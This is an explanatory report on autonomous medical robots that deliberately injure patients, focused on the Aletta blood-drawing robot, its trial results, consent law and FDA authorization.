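# Robots that injure on purpose: autonomous blood draws, injections and surgical cuts

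## When an injury is not a harm: the background

Some robots can do their job only by damaging a human body. Surgical robots cut tissue and mill bone, hair-transplant robots take follicles out of the scalp, and newer machines such as Aletta, which draws blood, push a needle into a vein. Engineers try to prevent most robots that work near people from injuring anyone, but these robots have to cause some injuries, so somebody has to decide which ones they may cause. Most of the difficulty in deciding this already arises when a person draws blood.

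### One blood draw

The World Health Organization's guidance on drawing blood, WHO (2010), gives roughly these steps. The phlebotomist, the person who draws the blood, checks the patient's name against the laboratory form, explains the test and obtains verbal consent. They look for a straight, visible vein in the crook of the elbow or the forearm, tie a tourniquet four or five finger widths above it, clean the skin with alcohol and let it dry. They insert the needle at 30 degrees or less. Afterwards the patient presses gauze on the spot and keeps the arm straight, because bending it causes a haematoma, a pool of blood under the skin.

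A blood draw makes a hole in the patient's skin and in the wall of the vein, and a bruise may spread around the hole. The needle may miss the vein on the first try or hit a nerve. The draw also gives a laboratory a sample from which a doctor may learn what is wrong.

The hole is an *intended injury*, meaning damage to the body that the procedure requires. The bruise, the miss and the hit nerve are *unintended injuries*, meaning damage that the procedure does not need. A bruise counts as unintended even though every phlebotomist foresees that some patients will get one, because a draw can be complete without it. A second needle stick after a miss also counts as unintended, even though someone does it on purpose, because the draw needed only one hole. The diagnosis is the benefit, and people accept the injuries to get it.

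How often the unneeded damage occurs depends a good deal on what one counts. *Complications occurring from diagnostic venipuncture* (1992) covered 4,050 draws from insurance applicants at home or at work, and found minor bruising and haematoma fairly common. A randomized trial from 2026, *Effect of Early Tourniquet Release on Hemolysis in Emergency Department Phlebotomy*, recorded complications in 8.1% of patients with early release and 5.6% with late release, though the trial was too small to interpret the difference. Those totals count needing more than two needle attempts as a complication. The rates for "harm components alone", which exclude repeated attempts, were 4.0% with early release and 2.5% with late release.

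Reported nerve injuries are much rarer. A Japanese study from 2025, *30 second screening test and education reduce chronic pain incidence*, cites reported rates between 1 in 6,929 and 1 in 25,000, and a more recent count of 16 obvious injuries among 1,082,053 people, or about 1 in 68,000. The rates may differ partly because some counts include milder injuries than others. Nerves in the arm often run over or around the veins, so needles probably injure them often, but lasting pain is uncommon. It can continue for years, and a court awarded one patient with such pain $2.5 million.

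The smallest injury is not always the best, because it can leave the patient without a diagnosis. WHO warns that too large a needle tears the vein, but that too small a needle damages the blood cells and spoils any test that needs them whole.

### Two simple orders that fail

A robot whose only order is "do not injure people", which is close to the opening of the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, can never draw blood. Better cameras and a steadier arm would reduce misses and bruises, but even a perfect puncture breaks the order. Softening it to "injure people as little as possible" would still rule out the procedure, since not drawing blood injures the patient less than any draw. One could add an exception for injuries that medicine requires, but the exception would then have to specify which vein, how deep, how many attempts, and at whose request.

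The rule "do whatever helps on balance" has the opposite defect. It lets the robot draw blood, because a diagnosis is usually worth far more to a patient than avoiding a puncture that soon closes. But it also lets the robot draw blood from a patient who has said no, provided the test is useful enough. A stricter rule, "do whatever helps most", would rule out careless bruising but would still have the robot override a refusal, even though WHO's guidance gives patients the right to refuse at any time before the sampling.

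The English Court of Appeal considered a refusal of this kind in *Re MB* (1997), with far more at stake than a blood test. A woman who was 40 weeks pregnant, with her baby lying feet first, signed a consent form for a caesarean section. But she had a phobia of needles and would not let staff take blood or inject an anaesthetic. Doctors put the risk to the baby at 50% and saw little physical danger to her. The size of the injury did not decide what she would permit, since she had agreed to surgery but refused a needle.

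The judges held that a competent adult may refuse treatment for any reason or none, even if she or her child may die as a result, and that the question of her best interests then does not arise. They did not start by weighing a pinprick against the child's life, which would always favour using the needle. They considered what was good for the patient only after finding that panic had left her temporarily unable to decide, and then ruled that the doctors could go ahead. She signed a new form the next morning, and nobody had to use force.

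A sceptic could reply, with some justification, that the finding of incapacity let the weighing in anyway. The judges said that graver consequences call for a greater level of competence, which gives anyone who dislikes a refusal a reason to doubt the patient's competence. But they also said that panic and irrationality do not in themselves amount to incompetence, and they considered competence before benefit. Even if the needle would do the patient good, that does not settle whether anyone may use it.

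### How consent turns battery into treatment

Under English law, touching a patient without valid consent may be battery, which can be both a civil wrong and a crime, according to the Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009). Louisiana State University's medical-law text gives a similar rule for the United States, where unauthorized touching can be battery even if nobody intended harm. A skillful and medically useful needle stick can therefore be battery. Valid consent removes that wrong, although the physical injury is the same. Consent is valid if the patient gives it voluntarily, has the capacity to decide, and understands the nature and purpose of the procedure. It does not require a signature, and a patient who understands this much can consent by holding out an arm. Patients can also withdraw consent during the procedure, and the practitioner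 should then stop if at all possible. A patient who consented without being told of a relevant risk, and then suffers harm from the treatment, may have a claim for negligence, though not for battery.

### What the risk standard counts as harm

Engineers who build medical devices use a different vocabulary, which has no term for permission. It comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The current edition (ISO, 2019) defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people", and it also counts environmental damage and damaged property. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the needle, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has put safety measures in place.

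The intended puncture is a harm under the literal wording of the definition, because a hole in a vein is an injury and there is no exception for intentional damage. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives a cut as an example of harm under the standard. The manufacturer's analysis would then list the puncture as a harm with a probability of one and a very low severity. One could argue instead that a hole that soon closes does not damage anyone's *health*, but that reading would also exclude most bruises.

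The standard allows for harm that is certain to occur because it does not require harm to be zero. Manufacturers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the process includes an analysis of benefit against risk. ISO also excludes from the standard's scope any decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. It notes that some of these decisions depend on a practitioner's knowledge of the patient's health or on the patient's own opinion. A risk file can therefore include the puncture without recording whether the patient agreed to it.

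Injury and harm are different, though ISO treats them as the same thing. Injury is damage to the body. Harm, in the sense that matters for judging these robots, means being made worse off than in some alternative. A patient with a treatable illness is better off punctured and diagnosed than left alone. The same patient may be worse off with a clumsy robot than with a skilled nurse, even if both get the sample. Computer scientists have proposed a formula for harm, but someone must choose the alternative before harm can be calculated.

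### How much the robot decides

Machines that cut or puncture differ in how autonomous they are. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, summarized in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, splits the work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Surgical roboticists mostly use a simpler scale of six levels. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces this scale to an earlier framework by a different Yang. The version below follows *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). The examples at levels 4 and 5 are disputed.

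| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing; the surgeon works without a robot | An ordinary scalpel |
| 1: robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's direct and continuous control, as in teleoperation | da Vinci, whose instruments follow the surgeon's hands |
| 2: task autonomy | Executes a preset task with information that the surgeon supplies | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet after the surgical team completes a treatment map |
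| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the individual patient and executes it once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip surgery while the surgeon watches |
| 4: high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan itself and, after approval, can finish without help | Laser eye surgery |
| 5: full autonomy | Plans and operates without needing approval | The cardiac pacemaker |

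Lee and colleagues applied the scale to the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They identified 49 robots in 37,981 records: 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none above. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", which implies that the surgeon controls the instruments directly and continuously. By this count, that is untrue of the seven robots above level 1. No newer count seems to have replaced this one. A review from August 2026, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, still relies on it and reports no level 4 or level 5 device in clinical use.

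Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, disagree. They put laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at level 4, because the machine carries out the programmed removal of tissue once the surgeon has set or approved it, and they call the pacemaker level 5 "in all but name". *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) puts dental robots that drill the jaw to a plan at level 2. Supervised robotic bone cutting has therefore been assigned three different levels. Lee and colleagues ask who made the plan, while Gumbs and colleagues look mainly at whether a person or the machine does the cutting. The first approach fits the definitions better, since a laser that runs a surgeon's settings has selected nothing. Neither approach measures damage. A level 1 robot can hold a blade beside an artery, and Lee and colleagues concede that risk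 depends on the procedure.

*ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for autonomous robots, would nonetheless use a scale of this kind to set a limit. It would cap clinical actions on the body at "assisted execution", in which the robot is at most an instrument under continuous supervision. Its levels do not exactly match the surgical ones, but on a natural reading the cap would exclude bone-milling robots that surgeons already use.

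### What to ask of each machine

A patient learns little from a robot's level of autonomy, and more from how its makers specified the injury, what the patient consented to, and who certified the device and on what evidence.

A *specification* defines what injury the robot may cause, where, and when it must stop. For a blood draw, it would have to put WHO's advice into a form a machine can follow. Puncturing the basilic vein, for instance, risks hitting the artery and nerve beneath it, and inserting the needle where veins diverge makes a haematoma more likely. The specification also has to cover *abstention*, the robot's decision not to puncture when no vein meets the specified conditions. Engineers can write such limits in code, and a surgeon can draw them on a scan. A robot can also learn from recordings of people doing the task, but then there may be no written limit to inspect.

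Consent raises the question of whether patients must be told that a robot will hold the needle. According to the Department of Health, a trained student who takes blood for a patient's own care has no legal duty to mention being a student, because this does not alter the nature and purpose of the procedure. The same guide includes professional advice that patients should be told how an innovative treatment differs from the usual method and what extra risks or uncertainties it brings. While the robots are new, this advice seems to fit them better than the rule about students. Withdrawal of consent is harder still because, according to the guide, an apparent objection during a procedure may be only a cry of pain, and the practitioner should find out which it is.

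Of the 49 robots in the American count, 44 reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The other five took the De Novo route, for devices with no such predecessor. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3 and three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1.

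## A robot that draws blood: how Aletta works and what its trial found

Vitestro, a company in Utrecht, designed Aletta to draw blood from an outpatient's arm without a person holding the needle. In 2024 the robot received the CE mark that devices need for sale in Europe, and the FDA authorized it for the United States in August 2026. Its task is close to the one WHO guidance describes for a phlebotomist, except that people still identify the patient and prepare the tubes.

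### One draw

A supervisor with phlebotomy training loads a cartridge of labelled tubes in the order the robot should fill them. The patient positions an arm with the machine's guidance, and either the patient or the supervisor presses a button to start.

Aletta first images the arm with near-infrared light. Haemoglobin absorbs this light, so veins look black, but the image shows only roughly where they are. Vitestro's chief executive, Toon Overbeeke, told Bristow (2025), in *The Robot Will Now Take Your Blood*, that it doesn't show a vein's depth, size or quality. The robot uses this image to model the arm and choose where an ultrasound probe should start.

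The probe then moves over the arm while the machine sprays alcohol, which disinfects the skin and helps the ultrasound produce an image. Software uses that image to work out the vein's depth, diameter and direction. Luuk Giesen, Vitestro's chief medical officer, said in the Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026) that ultrasound can show veins too deep for near-infrared light and is not affected by skin colour. Doppler ultrasound, which detects moving blood, adds the direction of flow, so the robot can tell a vein from an artery.

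Before inserting the needle, Aletta checks that the vein meets criteria for size, depth and orientation, according to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), a summary for clinicians. Giesen told Bristow that the algorithm rejects veins that are too small or too deep and that the needle goes in only when all the parameters are met. If no vein qualifies, the robot does not puncture the skin, and the patient goes to a phlebotomist.

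If a vein qualifies, the robot tightens a tourniquet, steadies the vein so it doesn't roll, and inserts the needle. The FDA puts the tourniquet after the choice of vein, but according to epocrates the robot applies it before the final criteria are met, which would make sense because a tourniquet makes a vein swell. The robot always inserts the needle at the same speed and aims for the middle of the vein. Once it detects blood flow, it fills the tubes one after another and turns them over to mix them. The needle stays still throughout because patients told Vitestro they dislike feeling it move when someone changes a tube. The design also hides the puncture from view.

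The needle then retracts and the robot presses a bandage onto the puncture. Vitestro told Mesko (2026, *What Really Happens When a Robot Draws Your Blood*) that staff add pressure by hand in a small percentage of cases. The supervisor checks that every tube is full enough. A draw takes about two and a half minutes.

### What makes it stop

Patients can pause or stop the procedure before the puncture. During the puncture, the patient or the supervisor can abort with an emergency button. If the patient moves too much, the needle automatically detaches and the draw ends. Other sensors can pause the robot and alert the supervisor. The FDA does not explain why the needle detaches, but presumably a needle still fixed to a heavy machine could tear the vein if the patient pulled their arm away.

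It makes sense for Aletta to do most of its checking before it punctures the skin, when stopping delays the patient by a few minutes. If it stops later, there may be too little blood in the tubes to justify the puncture.

Aletta's movement stop ends the draw whether the patient is withdrawing consent or only in pain. This protects a patient who wants to refuse, but one who merely flinched may need a second needle stick. It does less for a patient who says "stop" and holds still. The stops that Vitestro and the FDA describe respond to buttons and unsafe conditions such as movement, so this patient has to find the button or get the attention of a supervisor who may be overseeing two other machines.

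### The permitted injury, and what lies outside its description

Together, these conditions specify the injury that Aletta may cause. It may puncture a vein, but never an artery, and only if the vein's size, depth and orientation fall within set limits. For Aletta, these measurable limits take the place of WHO's advice to phlebotomists to look for a straight, visible vein. The robot must aim at the centre of the vein, hold the needle still, and end the draw when the tubes are full, the patient moves too much or someone presses the button.

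Outsiders can inspect only some of this. Overbeeke and Giesen name the parameters in their interviews but give no cut-off values. A depth limit is useful only if the software measures depth correctly, which depends on what Overbeeke calls "AI algorithms" to interpret an ultrasound image. The criteria for recognising a good vein on a scan are much harder to write down than a maximum depth in millimetres.

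The robot does not check every condition for a harmless draw. Vitestro describes a check for arteries but none for nerves. The robot also does not verify the patient's identity, so it could perform a draw correctly on the wrong person. Thijs van Holten, a clinical chemist at St. Antonius Hospital who led research on the trial there, told Bristow (2026), in *Robotic Phlebotomy Trial*, that staff still identify the patient and select the tubes by hand, and that errors are most likely in these steps.

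People also decide which arms the robot may scan. The trial's entry in a US registry, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), excludes arms with a tattoo, haematoma, swelling, infection, burns or extensive scars at the elbow. It also excludes paralysed arms, arms with a surgically made blood-vessel connection for dialysis, and arms on the side of a mastectomy. Ultrasound might reveal some of these, but staff learn about a mastectomy from the patient or the records.

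In 2019 Vitestro registered a study of an early prototype on 82 people, but the Dutch register of medical research now lists the study as one that will not start. Onderzoek met Mensen's *A multicenter, first-in-human study to investigate a venipuncture device prototype* (2019) describes a design that limited how deep the needle could go and allowed insertion only after an adequate three-dimensional reconstruction of the ultrasound images. Staff would have had a larger role under this plan, because a research phlebotomist would also have verified the puncture site.

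Aletta's normal sequence has no such approval step. Someone presses the start button before the scan, when nobody knows which vein the robot will choose. The supervisor watches and can intervene, an arrangement known as *supervised autonomy*. This comes closest to level 4 on the six-level scale that Lee and colleagues applied to surgical robots, because the robot selects the vein and can finish the draw without help, but a person still starts and supervises the session.

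### The trial and its denominators

The main evidence on Aletta comes from the ADOPT trial (Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing), which Giesen and 14 colleagues published in *Clinical Chemistry* in 2026. The trial covered outpatients at Amsterdam University Medical Center, St. Antonius Hospital and OLVG Lab in 2025. It was a single-arm trial, with no parallel group of patients whose blood a person drew, so the researchers compared the robot with rates from published literature.

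Vitestro paid for the trial and Giesen designed it. Several authors are company employees with stock options or equity, and others also hold equity, according to Dark Daily, a trade publication for laboratories. There is little room for bias in judging whether blood flows into a tube, but more in choosing the patients, benchmark and headline figure.

That headline figure, 94.5%, is *first-stick success*, the share of needle insertions that yield the sample at the first attempt. The table lists it with the other outcomes, using totals from epocrates. The counts marked "about" are calculated from the percentages.

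| Outcome | Patients | Share of the 1,743 screened | Share of the 1,633 punctured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable vein, so no puncture | 110 | 6.3% | not counted |
| Success at the first puncture | about 1,543 | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| Failure at the first puncture | about 90 | 5.2% | 5.5% |

Vitestro (2026) accurately qualified the 94.5% success rate with "when a suitable vein was identified". But its announcement describes the 1,633 people punctured as the patients enrolled, and leaves out both the 110 who were not punctured and the 88.5% success rate when they are counted. The trial's plan included a measure of abstention as a secondary outcome, the number of people punctured divided by the number included. Taking 1,743 as the number included, the result is 93.7%.

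A robot can raise its success rate by turning away difficult patients, without becoming more skilled. For example, a robot might succeed with 98% of patients with easy veins and 75% of those with hard ones. In a clinic with 800 easy patients and 200 hard ones, it would succeed with 934 of 1,000, or 93.4%, if it tried everyone. If it turned away all the hard patients, its rate would rise to 98%, but those 200 people would still need a phlebotomist.

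Skipping some draws cannot have changed Aletta's success rate by that much. If it had tried the 110 it skipped, its rate over everyone would have been between 88.5% (missing them all) and 94.8% (missing none). The true rate is probably well inside that range, since the software presumably rejected these veins for good reason.

It is harder to decide which of Aletta's success rates to compare with human performance. Epocrates gives a published range of 93% to 97% for trained US phlebotomists, which includes Aletta's 94.5%. But that rate leaves out patients the robot never stuck, so the comparison favors the robot if the phlebotomists tried nearly every patient. The 88.5% rate is too harsh because it counts those patients as failed needle sticks.

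A laboratory manager might care more about how many patients would need only one needle stick if the robot and the staff worked together. If phlebotomists succeeded at the first attempt with 75% to 85% of the 110 patients whose veins the robot rejected, the usual range for manual draws in patients with difficult veins, the combined rate would be 93% to 94% of all 1,743 patients. This is a rough estimate, and the rate would be lower if the rejected veins were unusually bad. Still, it suggests that a department with Aletta would do about as well as one without it, which is a respectable result for a department short of staff.

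Comparing the robot with phlebotomists at the same hospital would be more informative than comparing it with a published range. The director of pathology clinical services at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago told Albert (2025) that the first-stick success rate there is about 92%. A robot with a 94.5% rate would be an improvement at that hospital but a step down at one that achieves 97%. The trial does not establish whether the robot would be an improvement at the three Dutch hospitals.

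Rejection rates also differ between machines. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot*, a Chinese study, reports that its robot rejected only 50 of 6,016 patients. Its success rate among patients who were punctured was 94.3%, almost the same as Aletta's. Among everyone who reached the robot, the rate was 93.6%, compared with 88.5% for Aletta, mostly because Aletta rejected a larger share of patients. The patients and the definitions of success may differ between the studies, so this does not show that the Chinese robot is better.

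### Difficult veins

Abstention matters most for the patients Vitestro set out to help. Overbeeke traces the company's origin to a friend whose father had a series of missed punctures during cancer treatment. In the trial, first-stick success was 92.7% among patients who described their own veins as difficult, 93.4% among older patients and 97.4% among those with obesity. Success in patients with obesity was above the overall rate, which fits Giesen's point that ultrasound can find deep veins that a person can't see or feel.

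Aletta's 92.7% success rate is well above the 75% to 85% typical of manual draws in difficult patients, but it covers only patients in whom the robot found a suitable vein. The manual figure may include people whom Aletta would have turned away. The 110 may well have included many patients with difficult veins. If so, part of the robot's lead comes from leaving out the hardest cases. Part of the lead is probably real, given the advantage of ultrasound, but these totals are not enough to work out how much.

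Patients still benefit when the robot declines to attempt a puncture. A missed puncture yields no sample and usually leads to another, while a rejected patient has only had an arm scanned and sprayed with alcohol. The man whose missed punctures led to the company's founding would have been better off if a machine had declined to try than if it had missed. He would still have needed someone who could find a vein, so declining works as a safety feature only if a skilled person is available to take over.

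### Older figures from the same trial

ADOPT has several phases, and Vitestro has announced results more than once. In May 2024 it reported on 609 participants in an earlier part of the trial, including the pivotal phase, B1, which the company needed for European approval. *Vitestro's robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints* (Deswal, 2024) reports that 95% of draws in this group succeeded on the first stick and 1.3% of participants had mild adverse events. For 83%, pain was comparable to or less than that of a manual draw.

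These patients should not be added to the 1,633, because Vitestro was still changing the machine, staff at first performed several steps by hand, and the definition of success changed between phases. According to the ADOPT registry entry, a draw in the early phases succeeded if blood flowed into the tubes at the first attempt, even if the tubes did not fill. In a later phase, C2, all the tubes had to fill sufficiently without a second puncture. Phase B1 was supposed to show that the robot was no worse than manual drawing, but only phase B2 had a manual control group, so B1 too must have relied on an outside benchmark.

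Interim figures need even more caution. At a conference in 2025, Vitestro presented 99% first-stick success in patients with difficult veins and no device-related adverse events. In the published paper, first-stick success was 92.7% in patients with difficult veins, and adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws.

### Injuries the trial counted and injuries it could miss

The adverse event rate was 0.6%, or about ten of 1,633 draws. All the events were mild and had no lasting effects. Most were vasovagal reactions, in which a patient feels faint or faints, and others were minor haematomas, according to The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026).

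The adverse event rate evidently excludes missed punctures, since there were about 90 of them, even though a patient who is punctured again because of a miss has suffered an unintended injury. If each miss led to another needle stick, 5.5% of the patients the robot punctured had an unneeded puncture, roughly nine times the official adverse event rate. Published miss rates for human phlebotomists range from 3% to 7%, so this problem is not particular to Aletta.

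Bruises may also be undercounted. Van Holten says that the robot still causes occasional bruising, comparable to routine practice, and that nobody can prevent it completely. The registry lists the seven-day follow-up as *passive*, which probably means that the researchers waited for patients to report problems. Few people call a hospital about a small bruise. The 1992 study of insurance applicants found minor bruising fairly common, so the 0.6% probably reflects what patients reported more than how often they bruised.

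The trial was too small to measure how often Aletta injures nerves. When a complication occurs zero times in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is approximately 3/*n*. The description of the adverse events implies that none of the 1,633 patients had a nerve injury, which would put the limit at about 1 in 540. Reported rates for human phlebotomists run from 1 in 6,929 to about 1 in 68,000, so Aletta could injure nerves ten times as often as a person does and this trial would probably not reveal it. Even 10,000 draws without a nerve injury would lower the limit only to about 1 in 3,300. Vitestro had done nearly that many draws by January 2026, so routine use may eventually establish the rate if someone records the injuries.

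Haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells, can spoil a sample and force a second draw. It affected 0.3% of the robot's samples, which is below typical laboratory rates and, according to Giesen, below the rate for manual draws at the same hospitals. He credits the robot's uniform technique, from the timing of the tourniquet to the way it inverts the tubes. Reducing haemolysis also reduces needless injury, because a puncture that yields a spoiled sample doesn't benefit the patient.

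### A puncture for somebody else's benefit

Many ADOPT participants accepted a puncture that their own blood test did not require. In phases A1, B1, B2 and C1, outpatients who came for a blood test had both a manual draw, which supplied the sample for their doctor, and a draw by the robot for research. In B2, patients had a needle in each arm.

The robot's draw replaced the manual one only in phase C2, which was by far the largest phase, with 8,744 of the 13,618 participants in the original plan. At most 3,374 were to take part in the phases with an extra puncture, and 1,500 in tests without a needle. Vitestro has since raised the planned enrolment to 44,658 and added two phases, B3 and C3, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing*.

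The extra hole may be physically identical to the replacement hole, but someone in C2 would have had a needle stick anyway, while someone in B1 would have gone home with one hole instead of two. The Dutch register entry, Onderzoek met Mensen's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing* (2022), lists the burden as one or two punctures over 5 to 20 minutes and describes the risks as comparable to those of a manual draw. That comparison is appropriate for C2, but the relevant comparison for B1 is with no second puncture, which makes the participant slightly worse off.

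Consent therefore matters more. People may accept a small injury to benefit others, as blood donors do, provided they understand whom it benefits. A Dutch medical ethics committee approved the study in July 2022 and four amendments by the end of 2024. The rules excluded anyone who lacked the capacity to decide or was unable to follow instructions. Both exclusions keep researchers from giving an extra puncture to someone who cannot agree to it, and the second also helps because the machine needs a still arm.

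The published results probably come mostly from people who agreed to a robot draw in place of their regular one. Giesen recalls that staff called in patients at random as they arrived with their test forms and asked whether the robot could do that day's draw. This matches phase C2, although neither he nor Vitestro's announcement names the phase. If it was C2, the stricter definition of success would apply to the 94.5%. Patients who agreed would also have accepted a possible second puncture from the robot if their tubes did not fill.

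Mayo Clinic will lead a planned two-part study at several American hospitals. In the first part, healthy participants will give paired samples. In the second, patients who already need a blood test will consent to have the robot draw their blood instead of a person. Brooke Katzman of Mayo Clinic expected each robot to have its own supervisor, rather than one supervisor for three robots, partly because obtaining consent takes time.

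### Would patients choose it?

Of the Dutch patients whose blood the robot drew, 90% rated the pain as similar to or less than that of a manual draw. Vitestro also announced that 82% would prefer the robot next time or had no preference. JUCM's *Blood Drawing Robot Rarely Misses. Patients Seem To Like It* splits that figure into 46.8% who preferred the robot and 34.9% who did not mind. The remaining 18% wanted a person. These are good results for an unfamiliar machine, but fewer than half of the patients actively preferred it, and everyone surveyed had already been willing to try it.

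Van Holten noticed that younger patients were more reserved than middle-aged and older ones. The few dissatisfied patients mostly objected to robots taking over human roles and had little complaint about the draw itself. Making the draw less painful would not resolve that objection, and patients are entitled to refuse the robot because of it.

The American evidence on willingness is much weaker. Of 78 outpatients at Mayo Clinic, 86%, or about 67 people, said they would be willing to let Aletta draw their blood. But the machine they saw only scanned for veins and never inserted a needle. Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Patient Acceptance Evaluation For The Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device* describes it as a "non-functional, non-invasive only version" and calls the data exploratory. Giesen presents the result as a replication of the Dutch finding, but it replicates only the part about being open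 to the idea. What people say when there is no needle is weak evidence of what they will do when there is one. In *Re MB*, for example, a woman accepted an operation and then could not accept the needle.

Giesen told the Clinical Chemistry Podcast that patients "should always be given a choice" between the robot and a person. A year earlier he was more guarded, telling Bristow that Vitestro wanted to offer the choice "at this stage". Offering it was one reason to start with sites that see at least 100 patients a day. He now also hopes to see the robots in doctors' practices and perhaps pharmacies, where it would be harder to keep a phlebotomist free for all the patients who decline the robot.

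Declining the robot can also mean a longer wait. Northwestern's pathology director expects patients to be able to use the robot at once or wait for a human, and hopes the shorter wait will encourage them to join the study. A ten-minute wait would hardly make consent involuntary, but a two-hour wait might for someone who has to get back to work. Long waits may be more likely at the hospitals most interested in Aletta, because they are short of phlebotomists.

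## What the US regulator authorized, and how Europe differs

On August 19, 2026, the FDA authorized Vitestro's robot, Aletta, to draw blood from adults in outpatient settings. A supervisor trained in phlebotomy must oversee the robot and may oversee up to three at once.

The word "adults" excludes children, who have smaller veins and usually can't consent for themselves. "Outpatient settings" excludes hospital wards, where the robot would be impractical anyway. Brooke Katzman of Mayo Clinic told Albert that the machine is too large to move easily between rooms.

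The emergency department is a less clear case. Bob Gerberich, Vitestro's chief commercial officer for North America, told Albert that the current model may suit emergency triage and that haemolysis rates in emergency departments can reach 30%. American hospitals generally bill emergency patients as outpatients until admission, so the FDA's wording might cover this use. But patients who are confused or in severe pain are less able to keep still, find a stop button or consent than those who come for a routine test.

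The FDA generally regulates what manufacturers sell and leaves the practice of medicine to others. A clinic that ran four robots per supervisor would depart from the authorized use, but the FDA might have little direct power over it. The announcement leaves open whether Aletta's software enforces the limit of three. It contains no requirement to offer patients a person instead of the robot. Patients' right to refuse comes from consent law, which applies whatever the FDA decides about the device.

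### One supervisor, three machines

The supervisor starts each session. After that, according to MedTech Dive, the supervisor only confirms that the tubes fill in the correct order, checks that they are full enough, and responds to alerts. A trained professional also has to clean the machine between patients, and in a small clinic that may well be the supervisor.

Some of this work is needed only because Aletta does not yet connect to hospitals' laboratory information systems. Gerberich told Albert that Vitestro wants the software to confirm the tube order and add a patient identity check, and that the company plans sensors to measure how full each tube is.

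A supervisor with one robot can watch the needle go in and reach for the emergency button, but nobody can closely watch three arms at once. The FDA doesn't require such close watching, only that the supervisor "remains available to respond to any issues throughout". So during a puncture, safety depends mostly on the robot's own sensors and on the patient, with the supervisor as a backup.

A rough calculation shows how little backup one supervisor might provide for three robots. If positioning and scanning extend the two-and-a-half-minute draw to four minutes per patient, the supervisor would have two minutes per patient to do everything else, including loading tubes, checking them and cleaning, without leaving a robot idle. A slower supervisor would cause delays but no injuries. A supervisor who kept up would always be busy at one machine while the other two were working on patients.

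Patients whom the robot cannot serve take up more time. Roughly one patient in nine in the ADOPT trial may have needed a person, counting both those Aletta turned away and those it missed on the first puncture. At the pace above, three robots would see 30 patients an hour. If a manual draw takes five minutes, the clinic would have about 17 minutes of manual draws every hour. A supervisor who is drawing one patient's blood is not really available to respond to an alert about another. The clinic could keep a second phlebotomist nearby, but this would reduce the staff savings that make the robot attractive.

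Fainting is the other likely interruption. At the trial's rate of 0.6%, three robots would produce an adverse event about every six hours, usually a faint or near-faint. A fainted patient can't press a button, although slumping would probably trigger the movement stop. The supervisor would have to look after that patient while two other draws continued. Two such events at once would be very rare.

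Vitestro was aiming for one supervisor per three robots at least a year before the FDA authorized that ratio. There seems to be no published test of how well one person supervises three of these robots, and the planned American trial probably won't provide one, since Katzman expected each robot in it to have its own supervisor. The FDA may have seen unpublished evidence. Without it, the limit looks like a reasonable guess for a procedure in which most problems are mild.

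### "When it proceeds with a stick"

The FDA based its decision on clinical data showing that the robot's success rates were comparable to or better than those of trained phlebotomists "when it proceeds with a stick". That condition excludes every patient in whom the robot found no suitable vein. In the ADOPT trial, counting those patients lowered the success rate from 94.5% to 88.5%. The day after the decision, epocrates reported that the clinical data the FDA reviewed had not been published, so the agency may have relied on different figures.

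The condition is appropriate for judging most injuries. A robot can hit a nerve only if it inserts the needle, so nerve injuries should be counted per puncture. The condition is less appropriate for judging the robot's usefulness, because a clinic needs blood from everyone on its list.

The share of patients the robot turns away matters even more for comparisons between groups. The FDA says the data covered people with varying health and skin tones, and people who described their veins as difficult. A robot could puncture 95% of patients with light skin and 80% of those with dark skin, and succeed in 94% of the punctures in both groups. Its success rate "when it proceeds with a stick" would be equal, but 20% of the dark-skinned patients would have to wait for a person, compared with 5% of the light-skinned patients. There is no evidence that Aletta does this, and there is good reason to expect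 that it doesn't, because it relies on ultrasound, which skin colour does not affect. Publishing the share of each group that the robot turned away would show whether it does.

### A new type of device

By default, US law places a new kind of device in class III, the highest-risk class. Class III devices normally require premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A manufacturer that considers its device less risky can instead submit a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place it in a lower class.

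Class I devices need only general controls, such as registering the product and reporting serious problems. The FDA (2026) explained the test for class II when it classified the Phagenyx System, a device that treats difficulty swallowing. A device belongs in class II if general controls alone cannot provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but the agency knows enough to provide that assurance by adding *special controls*, which are requirements for one particular type of device.

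Aletta is a class II device. The FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (TPLC) database lists the new device type as a "robotic peripheral venous blood collection system" with the product code SIW. Its regulation, number 880.6975, is in the same part of the federal code as hypodermic needles, rather than in part 878 with the surgical robots.

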